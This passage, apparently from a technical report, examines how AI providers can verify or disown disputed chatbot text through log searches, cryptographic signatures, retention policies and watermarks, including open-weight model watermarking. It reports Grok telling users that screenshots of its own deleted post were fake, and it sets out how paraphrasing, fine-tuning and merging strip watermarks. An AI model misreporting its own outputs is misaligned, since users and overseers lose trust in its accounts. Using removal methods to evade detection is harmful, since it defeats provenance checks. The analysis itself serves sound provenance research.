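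A search for exact matches can miss a passage that has been changed slightly. The compact index described earlier reliably finds matching runs of 58 tokens or more, but six well-placed changes can break every such run in our 400-token passage. A program that reads text from a screenshot can introduce that many errors. The provider should also search for shorter runs before reporting that nothing matched.

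A wrong date is the easiest problem to fix. People often post a conversation days after it took place, and an evening on 14 November in California is already 15 November on a server that uses universal time. A provider that can search all its records should use the date to guide the search without ruling out other dates.

Committing to a log doesn't show how complete it is, but providers can measure how often their search misses a response. Staff or an outside auditor could collect 300 responses through ordinary accounts, spread across the products in proportion to their use, and then search for all of them. If they find every one, the provider can be 95 percent confident that the search misses fewer than 1 percent of responses, because a search that missed 1 percent would find all 300 only about once in 20 tries.

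If the person who made the claim names their account and agrees to a search, the provider can read that account's conversations from the days around the claimed date, instead of ruling out a billion conversations. It can then see whether any of them contains the passage, even reworded or translated. The person could still have used a second account, but they would have to explain why they named the wrong one.

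### Checking the rest of the claim

A post often includes details that the provider can check without any search. If the post says a certain model wrote the passage in March, but the provider did not run that model until June, the claim is false as stated. OpenAI disproved the Russian troll post partly in this way.

But a wrong model name may be an honest mistake. In September 2026 a video spread in which ChatGPT's voice mode gave its underlying model as GPT-6 and, shortly afterward, insisted that "seventeen" contains three e's. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice was actually running on an older model, GPT-Live-1 (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). The older model can pass questions to stronger ones but hadn't done so. Anyone who attributed the conversation to GPT-6 would have been quoting genuine ChatGPT output under the wrong model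 name.

Providers also use different models under the same name. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent testers of Claude Fable 5 found that some of their requests went to the less capable Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had then said that Fable 5 did not write the answers to those requests, the statement could have been true but misleading. A denial should cover the product the person used, whichever model answered.

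A provider cannot rule out a text on the grounds that its model "would never say that", because a user can ask a chatbot to repeat almost anything. Getting a different answer when sending the prompt again doesn't rule the text out either, because the software draws the words at random.

The provider can do somewhat better if it has the complete prompt. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing each token. If the passage contains a token that the software would have discarded at that point, the model can't have written exactly this text from that prompt with those settings. But such a token can also appear because someone changed a word afterwards, or because the prompt being tested lacks a line of the user's custom instructions. Small numerical differences between two runs can also decide whether a borderline token is discarded.

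Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text doesn't help if it has no access to the provider's records, because it can only write a plausible answer. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted as if it were Musk about his dealings with Jeffrey Epstein. The post disappeared almost a day later, and Grok then told users that screenshots of it were fake, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*. Grok also made the opposite mistake. When asked about a screenshot of an insulting reply attributed to Musk, it answered that the post "likely existed and was deleted", but Musk said he had never written it, as Mediaite's *'FFS!' Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim* describes.

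### Signatures that a provider can disown

*Undeniable Signatures* (Chaum and van Antwerpen, 1990) describes a cryptographic signature scheme with a procedure for denial. The scheme is meant for sensitive business commitments, where the recipient should be sure that the signer can't back out later but shouldn't be able to prove the commitment to a blackmailer or a competitor. Nobody can check a signature without the signer's cooperation, but the signer can't use this control to disown a genuine one.

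The signer has a secret number $x$ and publishes $g^x$, where $g$ is a fixed public number. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. The signature on a message $m$, also written as a number, is $z = m^x$. To check it, a reader picks two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and sends the signer the challenge

$$z^a (g^x)^b$$

The signer undoes the power $x$ and returns the result. If $z$ is genuine, the reply is $m^a g^b$, which the reader can calculate independently. The signer can't fake this reply for an invalid signature, because many pairs of $a$ and $b$ give the same challenge and each pair would require a different reply.

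A wrong reply can mean that the signature is forged or that the signer is lying about a genuine one. To find out, the reader sends a second challenge with new random numbers, $c$ and $d$, and compares the two replies, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The signature is forged if

$$(r_1 g^{-b})^c = (r_2 g^{-d})^a$$

An honest signer always passes this test, because both sides equal $z^{ac/x}$. A dishonest signer would have to invent a second wrong reply that is consistent with the first, without knowing the reader's numbers.

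Small numbers are enough to illustrate the procedure. Let the prime be 23, $g = 2$ and $x = 3$, so the public key is $g^x = 8$. The message is 9, and its genuine signature is 16, the remainder when $9^3 = 729$ is divided by 23. A forger posts 6 as the signature instead.

| Round | Reader's random numbers | Challenge | Signer's reply | Reply if 6 were genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a = 2$, $b = 4$ | 3 | 12 | 8 |
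| 2 | $c = 5$, $d = 1$ | 16 | 9 | 16 |

Neither reply is correct for a genuine signature. Both sides of the comparison equal 3, so the reader knows that 6 is a forgery. With numbers this small, a provider that falsely denied a genuine signature would have a 1 in 11 chance of succeeding. At the sizes used in practice, the chance is negligible.

The proof convinces only the person who took part. *Chameleon Signatures* (Krawczyk and Rabin, 2017) calls such proofs non-transferable. Anyone can pick $a$ and $b$ and write down a challenge with the matching reply, so a transcript proves nothing to anyone else. If a journalist checked a chatbot's signature this way, the journalist's readers would have to trust the journalist or question the provider themselves. The provider could also refuse to answer, which would leave the question unresolved.

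The post contains no signature, which is the larger difficulty for a provider accused over our passage, because the procedure can only test a particular number $z$ that somebody has presented. In this scheme every message has exactly one valid signature, $m^x$, whether or not the provider ever calculated it, so nothing in the 300 words can show that the provider never signed them. Ordinary digital signatures have the same limit, though forged ones are easier to disown because anyone can run the check and see them fail.

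### How companies have answered disputed quotations

In May 2024 Google started showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers above its search results, to all US users. Strange answers soon went viral, including advice to put glue on pizza and, as Quartz reported, a suggestion that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post by its search chief Liz Reid, acknowledged that some odd answers were real and traced the advice to eat rocks to a satirical article. It also said that many screenshots were fake, and that supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared".

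That is an exclusion, which is a stronger claim than "we found no record", but the post doesn't describe the search behind it. It invites readers to run the queries themselves, which is a poor test because Google had by then made more than a dozen changes to the feature, including limits on satire and on material from forums. A genuine answer from the week before might no longer have appeared.

OpenAI gave a vaguer denial in December 2025, when users posted screenshots of what looked like advertising in ChatGPT. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Nick Turley denies ChatGPT ad tests, says viral screenshots "not real"* (2025) reports that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the screenshots "either not real or not ads". These are incompatible claims, and a user with a genuine screenshot couldn't tell which one applied to it. Briefly's *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says posts appearing to show in-app ads*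 reports that another executive, Mark Chen, conceded that the company "fell short" and had turned off that kind of suggestion. So at least some of the screenshots were probably real, and the dispute was about whether they showed ads.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, created a different problem by letting users rewrite a bot's replies. The site labeled these replies "edited", according to Michigan Public's (2024) account of a lawsuit over the bots' conversations with minors. A cropped screenshot can leave out the label, so that the user's words appear on the provider's own website as if the model wrote them. A provider with such a feature must search the model's original replies as well as the displayed versions. The company later stopped minors from editing replies, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

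Sometimes the company doesn't dispute that its model wrote the quoted words, but argues that they were taken out of context. The family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him about suicide. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI responded that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context" and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. This allowed the court, but not the public, to check the quotations against the full transcripts.

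### Wording the answer

A provider should use "fake" only when it can exclude the text, and should state in every answer what it searched. Suppose the post dates our passage to 14 November and the provider replies on 5 December. If it finds the passage, it could write:

> We confirm that our chat app sent this text, word for word, on 14 November 2026. Neither the user's messages nor their saved instructions contained it beforehand.

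The second sentence deals with echoed text. If the user did supply the passage, the provider should say so there. If the search finds nothing but has gaps, the answer should name them:

> We found no evidence that this text came from our model, but it may have. We searched the responses that our chat app sent from 12 to 16 November and found no match. Users had deleted some conversations from those days, and the search did not cover business customers or other companies' apps. Our detector found no watermark. It misses the watermark in about 5 percent of unedited passages of this length, and in most of those where someone has changed a quarter of the words.

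The provider can go further if it kept everything and has tested its search:

> None of the responses that our chat app sent from 12 to 16 November contains this passage or any ten consecutive tokens of it, apart from common phrases. We hold every response from those days, including those that users deleted, and a test search on 2 December found all 300 sample responses. This rules out a word-for-word copy from those responses, but not a paraphrase, a translation, text from an earlier conversation or a response sent through another company's service.

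## What each method costs users in privacy

A provider can rule out that its chatbot wrote our 300-word passage only if it has kept every response from the period, including those that users deleted. People who delete a conversation about a diagnosis or a divorce usually want the provider to erase it too.

### How long providers keep conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic keep saved consumer chats until the user deletes them, then erase them within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google keeps them for 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The retention periods for business customers and developers come from OpenAI's developer guide, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Additional usage policies*.

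| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | 72 hours |
| API requests | Up to 30 days, longer for some features | Up to 30 days, longer for some features | 55 days |
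| Zero-retention contracts | Approved customers | Eligible customers, with limits on the strongest models | Approved projects |

If someone generated our passage through an API on 14 November, OpenAI and Anthropic would normally have deleted it by 14 December, and Google by 8 January. Google would have deleted a temporary Gemini chat by 17 November, but OpenAI could still have an ordinary ChatGPT conversation ten years later.

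Some copies last much longer. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and may keep chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes the originals. A provider might find our passage in such a copy but be unable to tell who received it.

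With some exceptions, a provider under a zero-retention contract does not keep prompts and responses, so it has nothing to search. Google still stores them for 30 days when a developer lets Gemini consult Google Search, and Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models since June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a forbidden prompt hundreds of times.

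Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on those terms, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy now lets eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for a limited time, until they can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. OpenAI took a similar approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks on data that the customer stores or encrypts. In both cases a record may exist, but the provider would have to ask its customers to search for our passage.

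App developers may also hold copies of conversations that Google has already deleted. Google's *Data logging and sharing* states that logging is on by default for Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026, and the developer controls those logs.

A provider that keeps logs may have promised not to use them to check where a text came from. Google uses its 55-day API logs only to enforce its usage policies, which hardly covers answering a stranger who asks who wrote a post.

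### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their journalism. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in TechRound).

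The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or zero-retention customers, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 26 June, according to Gülen's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September, but in October it still held data from April to September 2025 that users might have thought was deleted. Only a small legal and security team could open it.

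In a separate dispute over access to the logs, the newspapers asked for 120 million conversations and ended up with a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded business and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample also excluded temporary and deleted chats.

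OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the news organisations. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He called users' privacy interests "sincere", as National Law Review reports, but found that the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect them. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

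OpenAI in effect offered to run a log lookup itself. The court rejected the offer, so the other side of the lawsuit was to receive millions of conversations from people who had nothing to do with the case. The same could happen in a dispute over our passage, because the provider's opponent would have just as much reason to distrust a search it couldn't repeat.

On 9 July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that OpenAI already had de-identified, searchable logs when it persuaded them to accept the smaller sample. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they also accuse OpenAI of deleting conversations and concealing its search tools for two years. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, describes two of the alleged tools, a store of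 about 78 million anonymised conversations and a filter that recorded when ChatGPT's output repeated existing text.

OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and defended its disclosure efforts (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The copyright case itself was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

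### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company to erase their personal data, for example when the company no longer needs it for its original purpose. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if the law of the EU or a member state requires it to keep the data. A US court order is neither, so the May 2025 order put OpenAI under two conflicting duties. OpenAI complied with the order while appealing it. By October it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

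Once someone disputes our passage, a provider could reasonably use the exception for legal claims to keep the relevant conversation. It would have a much weaker case for keeping a billion responses a day because someone might dispute one of them.

A committed log makes erasure harder because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The provider can still allow erasure by hashing each response with a different random salt. When a user asks for erasure, the provider destroys the salt and the text. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can match it to a response.

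To look for our passage among a billion salted hashes, the provider would have to hash it a billion times, once with each salt. That takes about eight minutes on a processor core that computes two million hashes a second. Salting also rules out the short proof that a text is absent from a sorted log, because the passage has a different hash under every salt.

### Keeping only hashes

A provider could delete the text and keep unsalted hashes. Nobody could recover our 400-token passage from its hash, because there are too many possible passages to try, but a formulaic reply is much easier to recover. Suppose a clinic's chatbot always sends the same sentence and changes only the patient's surname, the drug and the dose. With 10,000 surnames, 200 drugs and 20 doses, one CPU core could hash all 40 million versions in 20 seconds.

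An index for finding excerpts can be even more revealing. Suppose it contains the hash of every run of ten tokens, grouped by response. A thief who knows any nine tokens in a row, perhaps from a stock opening, can find the next one by trying all 100,000 or so possibilities until a hash matches. Repeating this for each token would reveal a 400-token response in at most 40 million tries. Winnowing, which keeps only about 4 percent of the hashes, largely prevents this because the thief would usually have to guess many tokens at once.

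The provider can also mix a secret key into every hash and keep the key on a separate machine. Someone who steals only the index then can't test guesses, but the provider still can, and a court could order it to.

Keeping the full text for 30 days and keyed hashes for a year would be a reasonable compromise. For the first month the provider could search for reworded versions and read the prompts to see whether the user had supplied the passage. After that it could only confirm exact copies and excerpts.

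### Matching texts that neither side reveals

In private matching, someone can find out whether a text is in the provider's log without showing it to the provider, and without seeing the other entries. The function $H$ turns a text into a number, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, as in the undeniable signatures described earlier. The provider has a secret number $b$ and stores $H(r)^b$ for each response $r$. The person asking about a passage $p$ picks a random number $a$, and then:

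1. The person sends $H(p)^a$, which reveals nothing about the passage.
2. The provider raises this to the power $b$ and returns $H(p)^{ab}$.
3. The person undoes the power $a$, which leaves $H(p)^b$, and looks for it in the provider's list.

A day's list of a billion 32-byte entries would take up 32 GB, too much to download to check one passage. The provider can sort the entries into 65,536 groups by the first 16 bits of $H(r)$. The person requests the passage's group and downloads about 15,000 entries, or half a megabyte, and the provider learns only which group the passage belongs to. Google has used a protocol like this to warn people about stolen passwords.

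Private matching finds only identical texts, unless the provider also lists excerpts. Nobody can compare two similar versions or check whether the passage came from the user rather than the model. Strangers could still test whether anyone's conversation contained a particular sentence, but each guess requires the provider's help, so the provider can limit the number of guesses.

### Signatures that authenticate leaks

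A provider that signs its responses doesn't need to keep them, but anyone who obtains a signed record, including a thief, can use the signature to prove where it came from. Email has had this problem for years. Mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) so that the receiving server can spot forged senders, and the signature stays in the message's hidden headers after that check.

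In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Some Democrats suggested that forgers had altered them, but many of the messages had DKIM signatures, which anyone could check against the mail providers' public keys. A valid signature showed that nobody had changed the signed parts of a message.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in 2020 that Google regularly change the DKIM keys it uses to sign email and publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so a signature would no longer prove that a leaked email was authentic. Mail delivery wouldn't suffer, because servers check messages within minutes or days. Green argued that lasting signatures make stolen email more valuable to thieves. However, journalists would lose a good way to authenticate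 leaks, including those in the public interest.

A provider's signature on a chatbot response can put the user's privacy at risk. In the designs described earlier, the signature also covers a hash of the user's question. Someone who gets into the user's account and finds the signed records could publish a conversation about an affair or a crime and prove that it took place. The conversation might name the user even though the signature wouldn't.

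Providers could follow Green's proposal and publish each signing key after, say, six months. A user who expects a dispute could get the signed response timestamped before then. A thief who found the signed response later, with no timestamp, couldn't prove where it came from, because anyone could have forged the signature with the published key. But a thief who got the response within the six months could have it timestamped too, and one who stole the user's timestamp along with the response could prove its origin at any time.

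### Signatures that convince only one person

A provider can also authenticate a response so that only its recipient has reason to believe it. The provider has a secret number $x$ and publishes $g^x$, and the user has a secret number $u$ and publishes $g^u$. Each combines their own secret with the other's public number to get the same key:

$$K = (g^x)^u = (g^u)^x = g^{xu}$$

The provider computes a tag for the response using a key $K$ that only it and the user know. The user recomputes the tag to check it, and since the user didn't make the original, the provider must have. Nobody else can draw that conclusion, because the user could have made a valid tag for any text. Even a thief who steals the response, the tag and the key can't prove that the response came from the provider.

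An ordinary encrypted web connection already works much like this, but its protection ends at the first server. If a reseller passes on the response, the tag still shows the customer that it came from the provider. This would expose resellers that substitute a cheaper model, without helping leakers.

A more elaborate version, a designated-verifier signature, proves that either the provider or one named recipient signed the text. A user could ask for one that names a medical regulator, check that it is valid and forward it to the regulator. The regulator would know that it hadn't signed the text, so it could conclude that the provider had.

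With deniable tags, a patient who received dangerous advice could convince the regulator but not a newspaper's readers, and the provider could publicly deny having given it. In Green's proposal, deniability protects the private person who wrote the email, but with a chatbot it also protects the company that gave the advice. The best default is probably a tag that convinces only the user, with a lasting signature available whenever the user asks for one.

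### Watermarks that identify the user

Claude's watermark has the same pattern for every user, and Anthropic says that even someone with the key could not use it to trace a text to a user. The provider may still be able to find the user by searching its logs for the text, but only while it still has the conversation.

A provider could instead give each user a separate watermark key, or encode a user number in the word choices. Deleting the conversation would then no longer protect the user, because every copy of the text would carry the identifying mark.

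Finding one user among a billion takes more text than recognising the model. An unrelated key reaches a $z$ of 5 on the red-green test about once in 3.5 million tries, so if our passage scored 5 with the right user's key, about 290 other users would also match by chance. To keep the risk of any false match to 1 percent, the provider would need a threshold of about 6.7, and the passage would have to be about 1,100 tokens long to reach that threshold 95 percent of the time.

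If there are only 30 suspects, such as the employees who could have leaked a memo, a threshold of 3.4 is enough. The provider would then trace our 400-token passage to the right account about 95 percent of the time.

Anyone with the keys and the list of accounts could identify the writer, including the provider's staff, a hacker who steals both, and police with a warrant. A detector that reported only the user number would let a school or newspaper link an anonymous blog to a job application, even without knowing whose number it was.

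The result could also point to the wrong person. The mark identifies the account that generated the text, but that user may have emailed the text to a friend who then posted it. A forger could also collect a prolific blogger's chatbot-written posts, learn the pattern of that user's mark and put it into something hateful. This would incriminate the blogger, whereas forging a mark that identifies only the model would embarrass the company.

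### What a file's metadata reveals

A content credential from Claude contains nothing that identifies the user, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*. The C2PA standard lets other software record much more, including small preview images of a file's earlier versions. These previews may still show a person who was cropped out of a photo. If a camera signs every picture with its own certificate, anyone can link an anonymous photo to others from the same camera.

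The standard allows editing software to remove some of this information from a file's earlier credentials, but users have to know that it is there. They are even less likely to suspect that a pasted text ends with a credential made of invisible characters. Ordinary metadata can reveal more than either kind of credential, since word processors often save the author's name in the document.

### Checking a text means handing it over

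Anthropic's file checker runs in the user's browser, and the file never leaves the device. Testing for a text watermark requires the secret key, so users have to send the text to whoever holds the key.

A teacher who asks an AI provider to check an essay gives the company the student's work, and a journalist who checks a leaked memo may reveal it to the company it is about. The provider also learns which texts people are suspicious of. If it still has its logs, it could search them for the memo and find the account that produced it, which might belong to the journalist's source.

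Checking a text with many providers at once exposes it to more companies. Under the centralised system described earlier, 20 might receive the same essay. The site could ask the user which provider they suspect, check with that one first, and consult the others only if the user agrees.

Removing names before submitting a text helps protect users' privacy, and a few small cuts barely weaken the watermark. Sending hashes of short overlapping runs of tokens instead of the text would add little privacy, because the provider could recover the words one at a time.

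A detector in trusted hardware would protect the text better if the newspaper could run the machine in its own office, because the provider would never see the memo.

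## Models whose weights anyone can download

When people run a language model on their own computers, no provider sees their questions or the model's answers, so no provider can say afterwards what the model wrote. If the person who posted our 300-word passage generated it on a laptop with an open-weight model, no provider would have a record of it.

The model's developer has no log of the conversation to search and can't sign the response, because it never passed through the developer's servers. A saved file gets a content credential only if the program that saves it adds one, and the user chooses that program.

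Anyone who downloads a model can switch off all the watermarks described so far without making the text worse. A downloaded model is only a file of numbers, the weights, and a separate program on the user's machine samples each token. The watermarks work in that program, so the user only has to change a setting or use other software.

Models with downloadable weights produce a large and growing share of machine-written text. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026) names Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5 as capable open models, and newer ones have followed. People also modify these models and share the results. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted almost 200,000 models, with over 200 million downloads.

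Open models also threaten the watermarks of closed ones, because people can reword a chatbot's text with a local model that adds no watermark of its own. *Mark my words* (Hijazi, 2026) cites a test in which paraphrasing removed the SynthID-Text signal in 58 of 59 cases. The test used a reference implementation, not Google's production system.

### Training a model to write with a watermark

A developer that wants to mark text from a downloaded model has to put the watermark in the weights. The usual way is to train a copy of the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. For each position in a large collection of texts, the original model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software shifts them toward the green tokens as usual. Training then adjusts the copy until it produces the shifted probabilities directly. In symbols, it reduces

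$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(w(p_{\text{original}})\ \|\ p_\theta\big)$$

where $w$ applies the watermark, $p_\theta$ is the copy's own prediction at position $t$, and KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Text sampled from the finished copy with any ordinary program contains unusually many green words, so the usual detector finds it. Scharff and colleagues made such a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the detector caught 98.7 percent of the copy's English texts, compared with 100 percent when the sampling program added the watermark.

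In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured how much watermarked text it takes for a model to accidentally inherit another model's watermark. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 questions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and varied the share that came from a watermarked model. With access to the trained model's weights, they could detect the watermark when 5 percent of the data was watermarked, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Without the weights, they needed about 10 percent of the data to be watermarked.

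These tests examine a model rather than a passage. The test on the weights scored 225,000 tokens. The other scored 600,000, which takes about 10,000 questions to the suspect model. The trace was also much weaker when the watermark depended on more of the preceding text. Among models trained only on watermarked text, the average result had about a 1 in $10^{44}$ probability of arising by chance for a red-green watermark that used one previous token, but 1 in 25 for one that used four.

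The TextSeal study by Sander and colleagues found that watermarks also survive when a small model is trained on a larger model's reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems with a watermark switched on, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 of its solutions. All three watermarks tested, including SynthID-Text, left a clear trace. For TextSeal, the probability of such a result by chance was about $10^{-110}$ ($z$ of about 22).

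That result came from scoring between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens. Since $z$ grows with the square root of the length, the same strength of signal in 400 tokens would give a $z$ of only 0.3 or 0.4, which is too low to identify our passage. The real figure would probably be even lower, because the test used the training texts themselves to bring out the trace. Some copies do inherit a strong mark, however, and these can produce the false evidence against the original provider described earlier.

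### Secret noise in the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) proposes a watermark that requires no training. The developer picks one block of weights in one layer and adds a small random number to each weight. These numbers, $\xi$, come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and serve as the secret key. The developer releases the altered model and keeps the original weights private.

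To test a text $y$, the developer runs the original model over it and calculates how a small increase in each of the chosen weights would change the text's probability. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, $\nabla \log p(y)$. If the altered model wrote the text, the noise should tend to point in the same direction as the gradient, since noise that made certain words more likely also made the model choose them more often. The score measures this agreement:

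$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot \nabla \log p(y)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla \log p(y)\|}$$

Suppose a block has only three weights, with $\sigma = 1$ and noise of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8. A text whose gradient is (2, −1, 2) scores $(2.4 + 0.5 + 1.6)/3 = 1.5$. A text whose gradient is (−1, −2, 2) scores $(-1.2 + 1.0 + 1.6)/3 \approx 0.5$. A real block has far more weights, so there are many more places where the noise and the gradient can agree.

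$\psi$ follows the standard normal distribution for any text written independently of the key, regardless of the text's author or style, so one can read it like the $z$ of the red-green test. Ideally the developer also knows the prompt, but in Block and colleagues' tests a wrong or missing prompt made little difference.

Longer texts are easier to detect. In a separate evaluation, Gloaguen and colleagues detected GaussMark in 99 percent of 200-token texts at a 5 percent false positive rate, so our passage would be long enough if nobody had edited it or changed the model.

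The noise lowers quality only slightly. On a set of school mathematics problems, the marked Llama 3.1 8B answered 61.1 percent correctly and the unmarked one 63.0 percent, while two other models did very slightly better with the mark. An AI judge comparing answers from marked and unmarked versions preferred the marked ones 45 to 50 percent of the time. The mark doesn't slow the model down, because the program that draws the tokens is unchanged.

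The key stays secret only as long as the original weights do, because anyone who obtained them could subtract them from the released weights and recover the key exactly. So a developer can't use this method on a model it has already published without the mark.

Watermark forgery matters less for a model that anyone can download than for a chatbot. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that someone who controls the model can make it write harmful text that carries the genuine watermark. If our passage had such a watermark, it would be evidence about which model the poster used, but not that the developer's safeguards had failed.

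### A proof that removal must do damage

Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, set out to design a mark that nobody can remove without ruining the model. Just before a model calculates its probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They add a fixed secret number $\Delta(v)$, called a bias, to the score of each token $v$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The model then slightly prefers some words and avoids others, whatever comes before them. The detector adds up the secret numbers of all the different tokens in a text:

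$$S = \sum_{v\ \in\ \text{distinct tokens}} \Delta(v)$$

In unrelated text the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel. In marked text the sum grows with the number of distinct tokens.

The proof can be understood geometrically. With a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the $n$ biases describe a point in $n$-dimensional space. Adding the mark moves this point a distance of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ in a secret direction. To remove the mark, an attacker has to move the point back, but can see only where it ended up. In so many dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the length of a step in a guessed direction lies along the secret one. The attacker therefore has to move the point roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the developer did, apart from a smaller logarithmic factor. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224. This takes the model far from the original in other directions,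 and Christ and colleagues use that distance to measure lost quality.

The mark resists removal only if the attacker has no better estimate of the original biases than the released values. The proof for text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases and that the writing is varied enough. These are strong assumptions, and the first fails for the models people actually use. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, no prominent open model has biases at this point in the network, so the developer would have to add them as a new component. The original biases were effectively all zero, and an attacker who knows this can delete the component and recover the unmarked model.

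Christ and colleagues tested the mark on the 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter versions of OPT, a family of open models from 2022. The models wrote stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens. On the smaller model, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 or more, the detector found at least 80 percent of the responses that contained 20 or more distinct tokens. The researchers then simulated an attack by adding further random noise to the larger model's biases. Noise as large as the mark left detection above 80 percent when $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.6. Noise twice as large could reduce detection to about 50 percent, but an AI judge then rated the text 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

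These results fit the theory, though random noise is a crude attack that makes the model repeat itself. The theoretical guarantee is also weak for short texts. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it is not useful below about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

### Compression, merging and further training

Most people who change a downloaded model do so for reasons unrelated to its watermark. They compress it to fit on a smaller computer, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a subject they care about. They also merge two versions of a model by averaging their weights, to combine their skills. Scharff and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models.

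Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, modified it, and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of texts in which the detector found the watermark, at a 5 percent false positive rate. With only 100 texts per version, a figure near 50 percent could be off by about ten points.

| Change to the model | Trained-in red-green mark | GaussMark | Secret biases |
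|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits each (GPTQ) | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Half the weights set to zero (SparseGPT) | 100% | 94% | – |
| Merged equally with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

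Compression barely affects the marks, because it aims to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text nearly erases them. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, the detector catches 22 percent of texts with the trained-in mark, at a setting that also flags 5 percent of unrelated texts. If our passage had an even chance of coming from such a model, a negative result would lower that chance only to 45 percent.

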